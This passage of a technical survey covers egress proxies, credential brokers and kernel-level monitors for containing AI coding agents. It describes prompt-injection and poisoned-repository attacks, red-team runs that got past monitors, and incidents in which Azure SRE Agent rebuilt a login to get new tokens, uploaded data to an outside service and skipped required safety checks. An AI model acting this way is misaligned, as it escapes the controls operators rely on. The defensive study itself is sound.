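A common way to set up a proxy is to put its address in the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY. This provides no coverage by itself because programs can ignore the variables. Many common tools use them, but Anthropic notes that Node.js's built-in web request function ignores them by default. The planted test can also open its own connection. The proxy has coverage only if the network blocks or redirects all traffic that would go around it.

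Anthropic describes one way to force traffic through the proxy: give the container no network and share a single local socket with it, through which programs reach the proxy. In *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under security restrictions, a firewall rule for the agent's user account rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from child processes. Before the agent starts, probes check that forbidden connections and attempted bypasses fail and that permitted operations still work. In *SNAS* (2026), an eBPF program on the host checks the address and port of every packet, and the proxy then checks the traffic again without relying on the host's decision.

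A tool can bypass SoundGate, the external gate for approvals and cancellations, if its developer forgets to connect it. Khan tested two ways to close this gap. Both make the gate the only network destination, and an operator could use either with a proxy in place of the gate.

| | Network namespace | eBPF hooks |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | The tool and the gate run in a namespace with only a loopback interface, which connects programs on the same machine | Programs on the kernel's connect and send operations allow only the gate's address |
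| What happens to a direct connection | It fails because there is no route | The kernel returns a permission error |
| What Khan tested | Repairs to all five Python frameworks, inside the namespace | Connections and separate messages, over both versions of the internet protocol |
| What it doesn't cover | Shared files, local communication between processes, shared memory | The same |

The send hooks are necessary because a program can send a UDP message without first opening a connection. Under either route, a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, so the developer can notice. Khan's framework tests used scripted plans instead of live models. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers would also need a path to the provider.

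Neither route stops a process from causing an outside effect through local channels. For example, the planted test could write a file to a shared folder that a backup service later uploads. Khan used a seccomp filter to block all three kinds of local channel in a small test, and Landlock for a tool that needed to write to its working directory. Local connections can also leak data, because a local service that can reach the internet could forward it. Joos and Pradel nevertheless allow all local connections, on the grounds that they never leave the agent's environment.

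Gopalakrishna's design redirects connections instead of refusing them. When a program tries to connect, an eBPF program records the destination and replaces it with an interceptor's address before any packet leaves. The interceptor identifies the process and container, then requests a decision from a verifier in another container. An LSM hook could refuse the connection immediately but couldn't wait for the verifier's decision. Each approval covers one connection to one destination, and the interceptor ignores approvals that arrive after the deadline.

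The system passed all 36 of Gopalakrishna's own checks, including tests of forged, repeated and late approvals. In a separate comparison, it held a direct connection that had bypassed an ordinary proxy. It added a median of 4.3 milliseconds per connection in a test on a single machine, so a connection to a remote verifier would probably take longer.

### Pipelock and the separation of secrets from the network

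Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source proxy by Joshua Waldrep. The agent holds the secrets but can reach the network only through the proxy, which has no secrets of its own. Any secret the agent tries to send has to get past the proxy's scanner.

The operator has to enforce this separation by cutting off the agent's direct access with a network namespace, a firewall or a similar control, because Pipelock doesn't do this by itself. Otherwise, a program can ignore Pipelock just as it can ignore a proxy setting. Even with the separation, the proxy can read some secrets, such as a code-host token that the agent sends in a request the proxy decrypts.

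According to its developer, Pipelock runs 11 layers of checks on each request, decoding several common encodings before it searches for 48 kinds of credential. It also limits how much data each domain may receive and blocks content that it can't scan. The article reports no independent test of how many leaks the scanner catches or how many harmless requests it blocks. Credential patterns work best for secrets with a recognisable format, such as access keys, so they may miss a configuration file that lists customers and internal servers. The data limit applies even to content the scanner doesn't recognise, but a small file may fit within it.

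### What an allowlist entry grants

An allowlist names hosts, but an operator needs to consider what each host will do for its callers. Let S(h) be the set of effects that the agent can cause through the service at host h, including any that the service causes elsewhere on its behalf. If a proxy permits every request to the hosts in a list H, the agent can cause all the effects in

E(H) = ⋃ S(h), for all h in H

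The operator chooses which domains are on the allowlist, but the owner of each service determines what that service can do and can add features without any change to the list. The allowlist in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains, so an operator who adopted it would have to consider what the service at each one can do.

The most obvious unwanted effect is a data leak. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives agents access to all the content on it, including other users' content, and that agents could use such domains to send data out. A rule on methods and paths can block uploads to other people's accounts, but it helps less when the unwanted effect is a download.

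*Avalon-M1* describes training tasks in which an agent has to fix a bug in an old version of a project. The public registry for the Go programming language also serves later versions, which may contain the fix, so an agent can download one and copy the answer through ordinary use of the registry. *Avalon-M1* concludes that a policy has to fit the task and not just the host.

A service may also have wider network access than the agent and use it on behalf of its callers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds this weakness in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

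One remedy is to replace a broad service with a narrower one. The sandboxes in *Beam Model Technical Report* can send registry requests to an internal mirror or to a selected snapshot of the registry. A snapshot taken before the bug fix would not contain the answer. But if the mirror fetches missing packages from the internet on request, the operator has to restrict the mirror's outbound traffic too.

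### The pull request and the planted test

The proxy cannot stop the planted test from deleting the outside file, because the deletion produces no network traffic.

A proxy that checks only host names can stop the test from posting the configuration file to the outside host, if the test can't bypass the proxy. If the test posts the file to the code host instead, the proxy has to decrypt the request and check its method and path.

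A decrypting proxy can read the pull request's repository, branch and title, as a check on the tool call can. It also reads the request the tool actually sends, which may differ from the arguments the model gave the tool. If a faulty tool sent the pull request to another repository, the tool call would look correct, but the proxy could refuse the request. However, the proxy normally doesn't have the user's instructions or a record of the agent's earlier actions, so it can't determine whether the user wanted a pull request at all.

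If the agent and the test suite share a sandbox, an ordinary proxy also can't distinguish their requests. Both then get every permission that either needs, so a planted test could use the rule that lets the agent open a pull request. An operator can avoid this by running the tests in a separate sandbox whose policy allows only downloads from the package registry.

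## The credential broker

Most outside services that an agent uses require an API key or an access token. These are usually bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. An agent that holds one can use it, but can also reveal it by copying it into a message, a log or a web request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) argues that this combination makes ordinary secret handling unsafe for agents. Encrypting the key on disk doesn't solve the problem, because the agent needs the decrypted key whenever it makes a call.

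A credential broker is a service that holds secrets and uses them to authenticate an agent's requests, so the agent never has the keys. Many agents still work without one. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds that users commonly paste keys into the chat. An audit in *Caging the Agents* found 12 keys in one healthcare agent's shell start-up file, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's cloud. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read.

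### A brokered request

CapSeal is a prototype broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. When an agent wants to send a request to a model provider, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The agent's software registers a session over a local socket. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the agent can't claim to be another process.
2. The agent asks to use a named secret for one kind of request. In the paper's example, the secret is the provider's API key, and the request must use the POST method, one host, one path and a given format for the body.
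3. The broker checks this against its policy. It can refuse, ask a person or return a handle, which is a reference that works only in that session.
4. The agent sends the handle with the content of its request, a sequence number, a single-use number and the time. These prevent anyone from reusing a copy of the message.
5. The broker checks that the handle is still valid and that the request stays within the agreed limits. It rejects any authorization header from the agent, adds the real key and sends the request.
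6. The broker removes credentials from the reply, returns the rest and records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

If the broker identifies callers only by user account, a planted test that runs under the agent's account can register a session too.

### What the CapSeal tests cover

Jin and colleagues set four goals. The agent must never obtain the secret or anything that works in its place, every use must stay within the agreed limits, captured messages must not be reusable, and the log must show any tampering. They claim the design meets these goals only if the broker and its policy engine, secret store and log work correctly, the operating system keeps processes apart, and the attacker has no administrator rights. They argue this from the design but do not prove it.

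They also ran scripted attacks against CapSeal and two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly.

| Outcome | Direct access to secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the API key | 100% | 0% |
| Revealed the SSH key, used for remote login | 0% | 0% |
| Used a credential outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
| Completed legitimate requests | 100% | 100% |

Only the API key test showed a difference between the systems, and it supports the claim that an agent can't reveal a key it never receives. The tests don't show whether CapSeal prevents misuse, because no misuse succeeded without it either. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, both measured on local targets. Jin and colleagues left remote SSH hosts and hardware-protected storage for later work.

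### Injected keys, short-lived tokens and fixed operations

A broker can add a stored key to the agent's request, issue a new token with fewer rights, or accept only a fixed list of operations and carry them out itself.

| | Key injection | Short-lived token | Fixed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends to the broker | A request without the key | A request for a token | An operation's name and arguments |
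| What the broker decides on | Each request | Whether to issue the token | Each operation |
| What an attacker can steal from the agent | No key | The token, which works until it expires | No key |
| Main drawback | The stored key may have far more rights than the task needs | The service must support narrow permissions | Each new kind of action needs new code |

*Caging the Agents* describes key injection with a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's. The agent sends its model request to a local address. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the reply. It also limits destinations, request rates and the amount of data. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the sidecar but can't take the key elsewhere. But these limits don't distinguish between operations, so if the stored GitHub token can delete a repository,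 the attacker may be able to delete it through the sidecar.

The paper covers 90 days of hardening the company's agents, but it provides no evidence about the sidecar from that work. Its comparison of the stages lists the sidecar only for the Kubernetes system, to which the company was still migrating. The virtual machines the company had hardened so far kept their secrets in files with tighter permissions.

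Cloudflare's outbound Workers can inject keys in the same way, while Pipelock leaves the keys with the agent and tries to stop them from leaving the network.

A short-lived token limits what the holder can do and for how long. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker for agents that pass work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent gets a token that can have fewer rights than the delegating agent's token but never more. The token is also tied to the sub-agent's own identity, so a thief can't use it without presenting that identity too. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 with a shared bearer credential.

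That difference follows almost directly from the design, because each token listed only the actions in the sub-agent's task. The simulation used no live model or real service, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product. Many real services don't offer permissions as narrow as a single task.

GitHub uses fixed operations in its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on its automation service. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary automation job shares one trust domain, so a rogue agent could reach authentication secrets. In Agentic Workflows, the agent's job has read-only permissions. *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent writes a structured request when it wants to open a pull request. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission checks the request and opens the pull request. The protection still depends on which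 operations the operator has enabled, since some can publish content or merge pull requests automatically.

CapSeal also uses fixed operations for remote login. The broker logs in to the other machine, checks its identity and runs a command that fits an approved template. A common alternative is to give the agent a socket through which it can request login signatures. This hides the key, but the agent can still log in to any machine that accepts that key.

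### Which effects need the broker

Let C(f) be the set of credentials that a service accepts for an effect f, and let A be the set of credentials that the agent can get without going through the broker. The broker covers f if and only if f needs a credential and

C(f) ∩ A = ∅

A credential broker's control doesn't depend on which tool or process makes the request. A built-in shell that bypasses a tool-call gateway still can't open a pull request without a credential, so Kodathala proposes a broker as the strongest of the three remedies for such bypasses.

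The condition fails if A contains a credential the operator has overlooked. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, Microsoft, 2026) describes how this happened with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. During an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to a file for reuse. There was no attacker, and the agent was only trying to finish opening a pull request.

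An agent can also come across credentials in its work. Azure SRE Agent found one in a customer's repository, repeated it in its investigation report, and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. A broker can't prevent this, because the secret arrives as ordinary data in a reply the agent is allowed to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model, but it can only remove secrets it recognises.

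Issuing a token to the agent also adds a credential to A. Until the token expires, the agent can use it without asking the broker again, and only the service checks each request.

The broker doesn't cover actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file. When Azure SRE Agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool to do so, it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service. The service required no credential, so only a network control could have stopped the upload.

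### Services that accept only the broker

An operator can also empty C(f) ∩ A from the other side by making the service reject every credential except the broker's. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, apply this to agents that change cloud infrastructure. In their example, an agent proposes to open port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. An admission service examines the proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate containing a contract C with the exact operation, target and parameters. The agent then sends the certificate and its request to the broker, which proceeds only if V is true:

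V = Φ_sig ∧ Φ_match ∧ Φ_time ∧ Φ_policy ∧ Φ_rev ∧ Φ_drift ∧ Φ_replay ∧ Scopeable(C, Platform)

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Φ_sig | The signature is genuine |
| Φ_match | The request matches the contract |
| Φ_time | The certificate is within its period of validity |
| Φ_policy | The policy is the same version as at approval |
| Φ_rev | Nobody has revoked the certificate |
| Φ_drift | The target's state is still close enough to what the admission service examined |
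| Φ_replay | Nobody has used the certificate before |
| Scopeable | The platform or a mandatory proxy can enforce every limit in the contract |

If someone removes the subnet after approval but before execution, Φ_drift is false and the broker refuses to open the port. If V is true, the broker obtains a short-lived credential for the approved action, makes the change and records the result. These credentials last 60 seconds in the paper's Kubernetes setup and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud (AWS), the minimum AWS allows.

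To stop the agent from bypassing the broker, an account-wide AWS rule denies high-risk changes unless they come from the broker or one of its sessions. In Kubernetes, the agents' accounts have no write permission on protected resources, and the cluster rejects any change that lacks the number of a valid certificate.

He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change the production system unless V holds. For each way of breaking the rule, they identify a check or an assumption that prevents it. The most important assumptions are that agents have no other credentials that allow changes and that services reject every identity outside the broker's path. The operator has to make these true in the actual system, as with the Effect Observability Assumption of David and colleagues.

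In tests, the broker rejected all invalid requests in nine scenarios of 1,000 cases each. Every scenario involved a fault that the broker had a dedicated check for, such as an altered request or a reused certificate. No scenario had an agent call a service directly with a leftover credential, so the tests didn't cover the assumption that matters most for coverage, that agents can't bypass the broker.

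The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change. Most of that time went to checking the current state and obtaining the credential. Revoking certificates stopped pending requests within 5.2 seconds, but an AWS credential the broker has already obtained can remain valid for up to 15 minutes.

### How the service limits legibility

The Scopeable condition is there because a credential can express only the distinctions that the service's permissions make. AWS can limit a credential to adding rules to one firewall, but it may not be able to limit the port. In the notation of the first section, the permission check then has

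o(open port 443) = o(open port 22)

even though port 22 is normally for remote login and opening it could be far more dangerous. He and Yu handle this with a proxy that compares the port and addresses in the request with the contract. The broker refuses the change if neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce the limit.

Permissions also tend to cover categories of work, which can include both harmless and harmful operations. GitHub, for example, has separate permissions for code, issues and pull requests. Services sometimes add finer distinctions, but operators can use only those the service supports. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* mentions an AWS condition that lets operators write different rules for requests through AWS's MCP server and for direct calls.

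A broker that injects keys can read the whole request, as a decrypting proxy can, so it relies less on the service's permissions. But it must still interpret each service's API correctly. Fixed operations are the easiest to interpret because the operator chooses their names and arguments, although text arguments such as a pull request's description can contain anything.

### Handles in Azure SRE Agent

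After the login incident, Microsoft moved Azure SRE Agent's tools into a microVM and kept the software that obtains credentials outside it. Programs such as git still ask for a credential in the usual way, but they receive a handle that outside services don't accept. When a program sends a request with the handle, the network proxy replaces it with a real, short-lived credential if four conditions hold:

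- the tool call that asked for the handle is still active;
- the request goes to the approved destination;
- it performs the approved operation;
- no earlier request has used the handle.

A handle for pushing to one repository therefore doesn't work for another on the same host, a restriction that an allowlist of host names couldn't enforce. The programs need no changes, whereas CapSeal requires users to adapt SSH workflows that rely on forwarding.

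Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a tool's process receives a real token. A list of steps in Microsoft's *security overview* says that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the process. Further down, the same page says that the proxy attaches the token and that tool code never handles it, and Microsoft's *Security Overview*, a shorter page, says the same. If the process did receive a real token, malicious code in it could copy the token.

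Mehta and Agarwal describe a product of their own company and report no measurements of how well the design works. They mention gaps that Microsoft found and closed. In one case, the agent could still perform a blocked action through another execution channel that skipped the checks. In another, an MCP server could expand what it offered after the operator approved it.

### Misuse of granted authority

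Even if no credential leaks, an agent can misuse an operation it is permitted to request. Azure SRE Agent had instructions to shut down and release virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which releasing a machine had been safe, and released this one without finishing the checks. It had the right credential and the authority to perform the operation, so to block the release, the broker would have had to detect that two checks were missing.

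In production, Microsoft currently allows reads, blocks deletions and requires a person's approval for all other changes. This is safe but slow, so Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by its operation, its target and the evidence for it. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design. Microsoft's documentation describes an autonomous mode that uses the agent's identity directly, so the approval rule may not apply to every customer.

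An attacker can use prompt injection to cause the same kind of misuse deliberately. In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a form of this problem. They argue that a valid credential is not enough and that the system must also establish that the right person authorised the particular action.

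Checking the user's rights helps when several people share an agent. Azure SRE Agent uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials are available, so a user with few rights can't use an administrator's. The check doesn't help when injected text steers the agent during the session of a user who has the rights. If the agent's own identity lacks a permission, Azure SRE Agent can ask the user to approve the operation with their credentials. The user then has to notice if the request came from an attacker.

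Narrower tokens reduce the number of harmful actions available but can't remove those the task requires. The broker by Dantuluri and Sundi stopped their confused-deputy attack because the token didn't permit the action. It would have allowed any request from the attacker that the token did permit. Similarly, the broker by He and Yu will carry out a harmful change if the admission service has certified it, a limit they accept.

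### The pull request and the planted test

Suppose the broker gives the coding agent a ten-minute token for one repository, with write access to code and pull requests. The agent needs both permissions because it has to upload its branch before it can open a pull request.

| Action | Effect of the token |
|---|---|
| Open the pull request | Permits it |
| Change another branch in the same repository | Permits it, unless the code host protects that branch |
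| Merge the pull request | Permits it if the code host treats merging as an ordinary write and requires no review |
| Copy the configuration file into the pull request's description | Permits it |
| Change another private repository | Prevents it |
| Open another pull request an hour later | Prevents it |
| Delete the outside file | Has no effect, because deletion needs no token |
| Post the configuration file to the outside host | Has no effect, because the host needs no token |

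If the tests inherit an environment variable that contains the token, the planted test can send the token to the outside host along with the configuration file. Whoever receives the token can do everything it permits until it expires. The operator can prevent this by keeping the token in the broker, but a test that can reach the broker may still send requests through it. The tests should therefore run in a separate sandbox with no connection to the broker.

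The broker could offer one fixed operation, which opens a pull request from the agent's branch. This would stop the agent from merging the pull request or changing other branches. It would not stop the agent from proposing a change with a security hole, because that pull request needs the same operation, repository and permission as a correct one.

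## Giving low-level monitors the context of the task

A check on system calls can catch the planted test's deletion, which a check on tool calls misses. But it can't tell whether the user's task called for a deletion, because the kernel never receives the task. Errico considers this limit serious enough to bar any product that only monitors the kernel from claiming to meet the AARM specification.

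AARM sorts actions into four classes, and kernel monitoring handles only one of them well:

| Class of action | Example | What a kernel monitor can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Always forbidden | Connecting to a known malicious address | Block it |
| Allowed unless the context rules it out | Emailing an outsider after reading customer data | Very little |
| Denied unless the context justifies it | Deleting test data at the user's request | Nothing, because it can't establish the justification |
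| Too uncertain to decide yet | Changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window | Hold the action, but not resolve the doubt |

According to Errico, the information that the last three classes require is "fundamentally unavailable at the syscall level". Errico still recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop, because it is the hardest kind to bypass, and says that a monitor can match kernel events with signals from the application. The dispute is therefore only over whether a monitor at that level can get the missing information from elsewhere and then make the main decision itself.

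Joos and Pradel give an example of what the information would change. An agent appends a line to ~/.bashrc, a script that runs whenever the user opens a shell. If the task is to add a directory to the user's search path, the agent needs to do this. If the task is to update a README file, it has no reason to, and an attacker could use the line to run code later. In the notation of the first section, o(a) = o(f) for the allowed write a and the forbidden write f. If the monitor also receives the task c, its observation becomes a pair:

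(o(a), search-path task) ≠ (o(f), README task)

The context repairs the monitor's legibility without changing its coverage, which was already good. But the repair works only if c is accurate.

### Matching system calls to model traffic

The agent's exchanges with its model contain the task and often the reason for each tool call. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that records these exchanges alongside kernel events, without any change to the agent. One eBPF program attaches to the library functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, where prompts and replies are still readable. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections, and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants. AgentSight links an event to a model reply using three clues:

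- the process that caused the event descends from the agent;
- the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call's arguments.

A second language model then reads the linked record and assesses whether the actions fit the agent's goal.

In one test, an agent had to download and build a C project whose README led it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model rated the record as a likely attack because the actions didn't fit the goal of building the project. AgentSight slowed three developer tasks by an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, which don't measure how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false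 alarm.

AgentSight also doesn't block anything, so it can give a monitor context but can't enforce rules. The second model works while the agent continues, and a file may be deleted before the assessment arrives.

Its clues would be weak for the planted test. A test suite can run for minutes, so the deletion may come long after the time window has closed, and the reply that started the test run doesn't contain the deleted file's name. The process tree would still connect the deletion to the agent, but not to a particular reply.

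*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to link system activity to a prompt as it happens, instead of inferring the link afterwards. When an agent sends its model a new prompt, an eBPF program gives the sending thread a number. The thread's child processes inherit the number, and so does any file they write. A process that later opens or runs such a file also receives the number.

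This helps with delayed effects. In a case study, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which isn't a descendant of the agent, later ran the script, which connected to an attacker's machine. AgentLoupe used the label on the script to trace the connection back to the original prompt. In another case, an agent wrote an instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start, and an independent session later followed it. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss the link in both cases, but they did not run it on them.

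Labels can also spread too far. If every process that reads a labelled file passes the label on, many of the machine's processes and files may soon carry it. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new number with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. AgentLoupe and AgentSight both only observe. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, while AgentSight slowed the same tasks by 1.7% to 4.5%.

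### Turning a tool's declared needs into an allowlist

A monitor that has to block an effect needs its answer before the effect happens. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose working out the answer before the tool even starts. Each tool comes with a manifest, which lists the files, hosts and other resources it needs. Each agent has a signed list of the most it may ever do. When the agent calls a tool, AgentKernel takes these steps:

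1. It checks the call against fixed rules, and asks a language model about the user's intent if the rules leave doubt.
2. It keeps only the permissions that appear in both the manifest and the agent's list.
3. It turns them into a list of permitted file paths, network addresses and name lookups.
4. It installs this list in the kernel through eBPF and starts the tool. Any process that the tool starts is bound by the same list.
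5. After the run, it compares what happened with what the agent had planned.

Suppose the coding agent may use the code host and the package registry, but the test tool's manifest lists only the registry. The test run can then connect only to the registry, even though the agent can later open a pull request on the code host with a different tool. An egress proxy shared by the whole sandbox can't distinguish between the two tools.

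A manifest provides little context because it describes what a tool needs in general, without covering this bug or this repository. A test runner must write to the repository it tests, so its manifest would permit the planted test to damage any file there. For a shell, a manifest broad enough to be useful would cover nearly everything the agent may do. The developer of a malicious tool can also declare more than the tool needs, although the agent's own list still sets a limit.

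Zou and colleagues claim that no process can go beyond the allowlist, but they also describe a guardian program that pauses a process after a violation. Their claim holds only if the eBPF programs are attached to hooks that can block a call. The paper describes an architecture but reports no experiments, and it leaves formal proofs of its guarantees to later work.

### Labels that follow the data

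An allowlist made before the tool starts can't reflect what the agent did earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for terminal agents that tracks where the agent moves sensitive data.

Tether runs each shell command on a temporary layer over the file system and records the command's system calls. A proxy holds any outgoing web requests. Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks these against a policy. It forwards a held request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far. It makes the file changes permanent only if the policy permits the whole command, and otherwise discards them.

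The policy uses labels, for example Public and Sensitive. Let σ(r) be the label of a file or host r, and let T be the label of what the agent itself has read. The sign ⊔ means the stricter of two labels. Leaving out some details, the labels change as follows:

```
read r            T     becomes  T ⊔ σ(r)
copy r to d       σ(d)  becomes  σ(r)
write to r        σ(r)  becomes  σ(r) ⊔ T
upload r to host  allowed if T ⊔ σ(r) is Public or the host is approved
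```

In the paper's example, a company wants to keep its server inventory private but lets the agent upload status reports to an outside site.

| Command | Label of the report when the command starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed, and the report becomes Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refused |

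The two upload commands are identical, and only their history differs. A monitor that records system calls can follow the data if someone has labelled the sensitive files. Errico is therefore too pessimistic in saying that the kernel can't determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files, but is right that the labels have to come from outside the kernel.

Tether's rule is also more selective than the one in ClawLess, which blocks all outbound traffic once the agent has read a sensitive file. Copying a file doesn't change T, so the agent in the example can still upload a different, public report. If the agent prints the inventory to its terminal, T becomes Sensitive, and Tether then blocks every upload to an unapproved host.

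System calls don't show exactly which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first. Likewise, a search command that opens every file in a directory counts as having read any secret ones, even if it printed nothing from them.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, the proof assistant that David and colleagues used for their contracts. They proved seven properties of its 24 rules, including that an agent that has read no data labelled Secret at the start never reads any. The proofs concern abstract actions, so they give no protection if the tracer misses some way of copying a file and the copy keeps its old label. In tests with an agent told to get past the monitor, 40% of attacks on an early version succeeded, partly because the tracer didn't handle hard links, which give one file a second name. Two rounds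 of repairs reduced the success rate to zero on the ten tasks tested.

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes while also pursuing a harmful side task. The baseline was Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews proposed commands.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
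|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. Tether got a perfect score, but Sistla and colleagues had refined its policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so the score doesn't show how the policy would do on unfamiliar attacks. They also left out runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can block entirely but can't yet track. They excluded attacks that break no data-flow rule too, such as harmful code in a file the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging content. Because the runs were recordings, the results don't show whether an agent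 can still finish its task after a refusal.

### Judging a system call against the task

Tether's context consists of labels and permitted hosts that someone prepares for each task. AgentBouncer, the checker by Joos and Pradel, instead gives a language model the task along with each doubtful system call.

AgentBouncer uses seccomp notification to suspend calls that concern files, programs, networks or processes. (The paper doesn't discuss the race between check and use that this mechanism can leave open.) Each call becomes an access request, such as "delete /etc/gshadow". AgentBouncer looks for an answer in this order:

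1. a decision on the same request earlier in the run;
2. a profile of 60 general rules, which permit routine actions such as running system programs and reading shared libraries;
3. an earlier decision that covers the whole directory.

If it finds none, it queries the model, called the arbiter. The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses any unsafe access, even if the access appears necessary. Otherwise, the less necessary an access appears, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.

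Web requests go through a decrypting proxy, and AgentBouncer refuses all other outbound connections. The arbiter therefore receives the contents of each web request as well as the task, and can compare a pull request with what the user wanted.

When AgentBouncer refuses a system call, that call fails with a permission error and the rest of the program keeps running. In one test, a tool for validating patches also tried to delete the system's file of group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, the validation succeeded, and the agent finished its task.

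### The AgentBouncer experiment

Joos and Pradel took 17 categories of harmful action from RedCode-Exec, an existing collection of risky code, and made five variations of each. They paired each of the 85 resulting goals with a bug-fixing task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. They then delivered every attack in four ways, which gave 340 attacks:

- **Prompt injection:** the task description includes a harmful command, presented as a setup step.
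- **Malicious tool:** the agent gets an extra tool that does what it advertises and also carries out the attack.
- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script is already on the machine, and the task description tells the agent to run it as a check.
- **Poisoned repository:** code in the repository carries out the attack when the agent runs the tests or imports the project.

The planted test in the running example belongs to the last group. The agent was mini-swe-agent, which can run any shell command. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the arbiter. The six baselines included the agent without supervision.

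| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No checks | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | Compares each tool call with fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | Classifies the initial prompt as safe or unsafe | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Classifies each tool call as safe or unsafe | 11.47% | 1.18% |
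| Drift | Compares tool calls with a plan made from the task | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | Judges system events after they occur and kills the process | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | Judges system calls before they run | 10.59% | 72.94% |

LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only because it refused most of what the agent tried to do. When there was no attack, it blocked 71.57% of harmless tool calls, and the agent completed only one task. The small differences in task completion among the highest-scoring defenses mean little, since AgentSentinel's lead over AgentBouncer, for example, is three tasks out of 85.

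AgentBouncer refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. Many of the mistaken refusals didn't cause a failure because programs that list files look up user names in a system file and show numeric user IDs when they can't open it.

Most of the 36 attacks that got through used system calls that were not obviously harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five of the 20 attacks that tried to write malicious code to ~/.bashrc succeeded because the arbiter was given the task and the file's name but not the text being written. Two other attacks succeeded because of stored decisions. In one, the arbiter had approved a harmless read and extended the approval to a whole system directory, which also contained the attack's target.

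### What the model added, and at what price

To measure the arbiter's contribution, Joos and Pradel removed it and refused every request that the 60 rules didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. None of the runs that completed a task changed the source code. They succeeded only because the benchmark accepts a patch that the agent submits without editing the repository.

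This shows only that AgentBouncer's own profile is useless without the arbiter. Other fixed policies might do better, because the profile had no rule that let the agent write to the repository. The Landlock policy earlier in this text has such a rule, as would almost any sandbox for a coding agent. A fixed policy that allowed writes to the repository and access to a few hosts might have recovered much of the lost work and still blocked many attacks on system files and credentials. None of the baselines was a sandbox of this kind, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better an arbiter is than a sensible fixed policy. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern.

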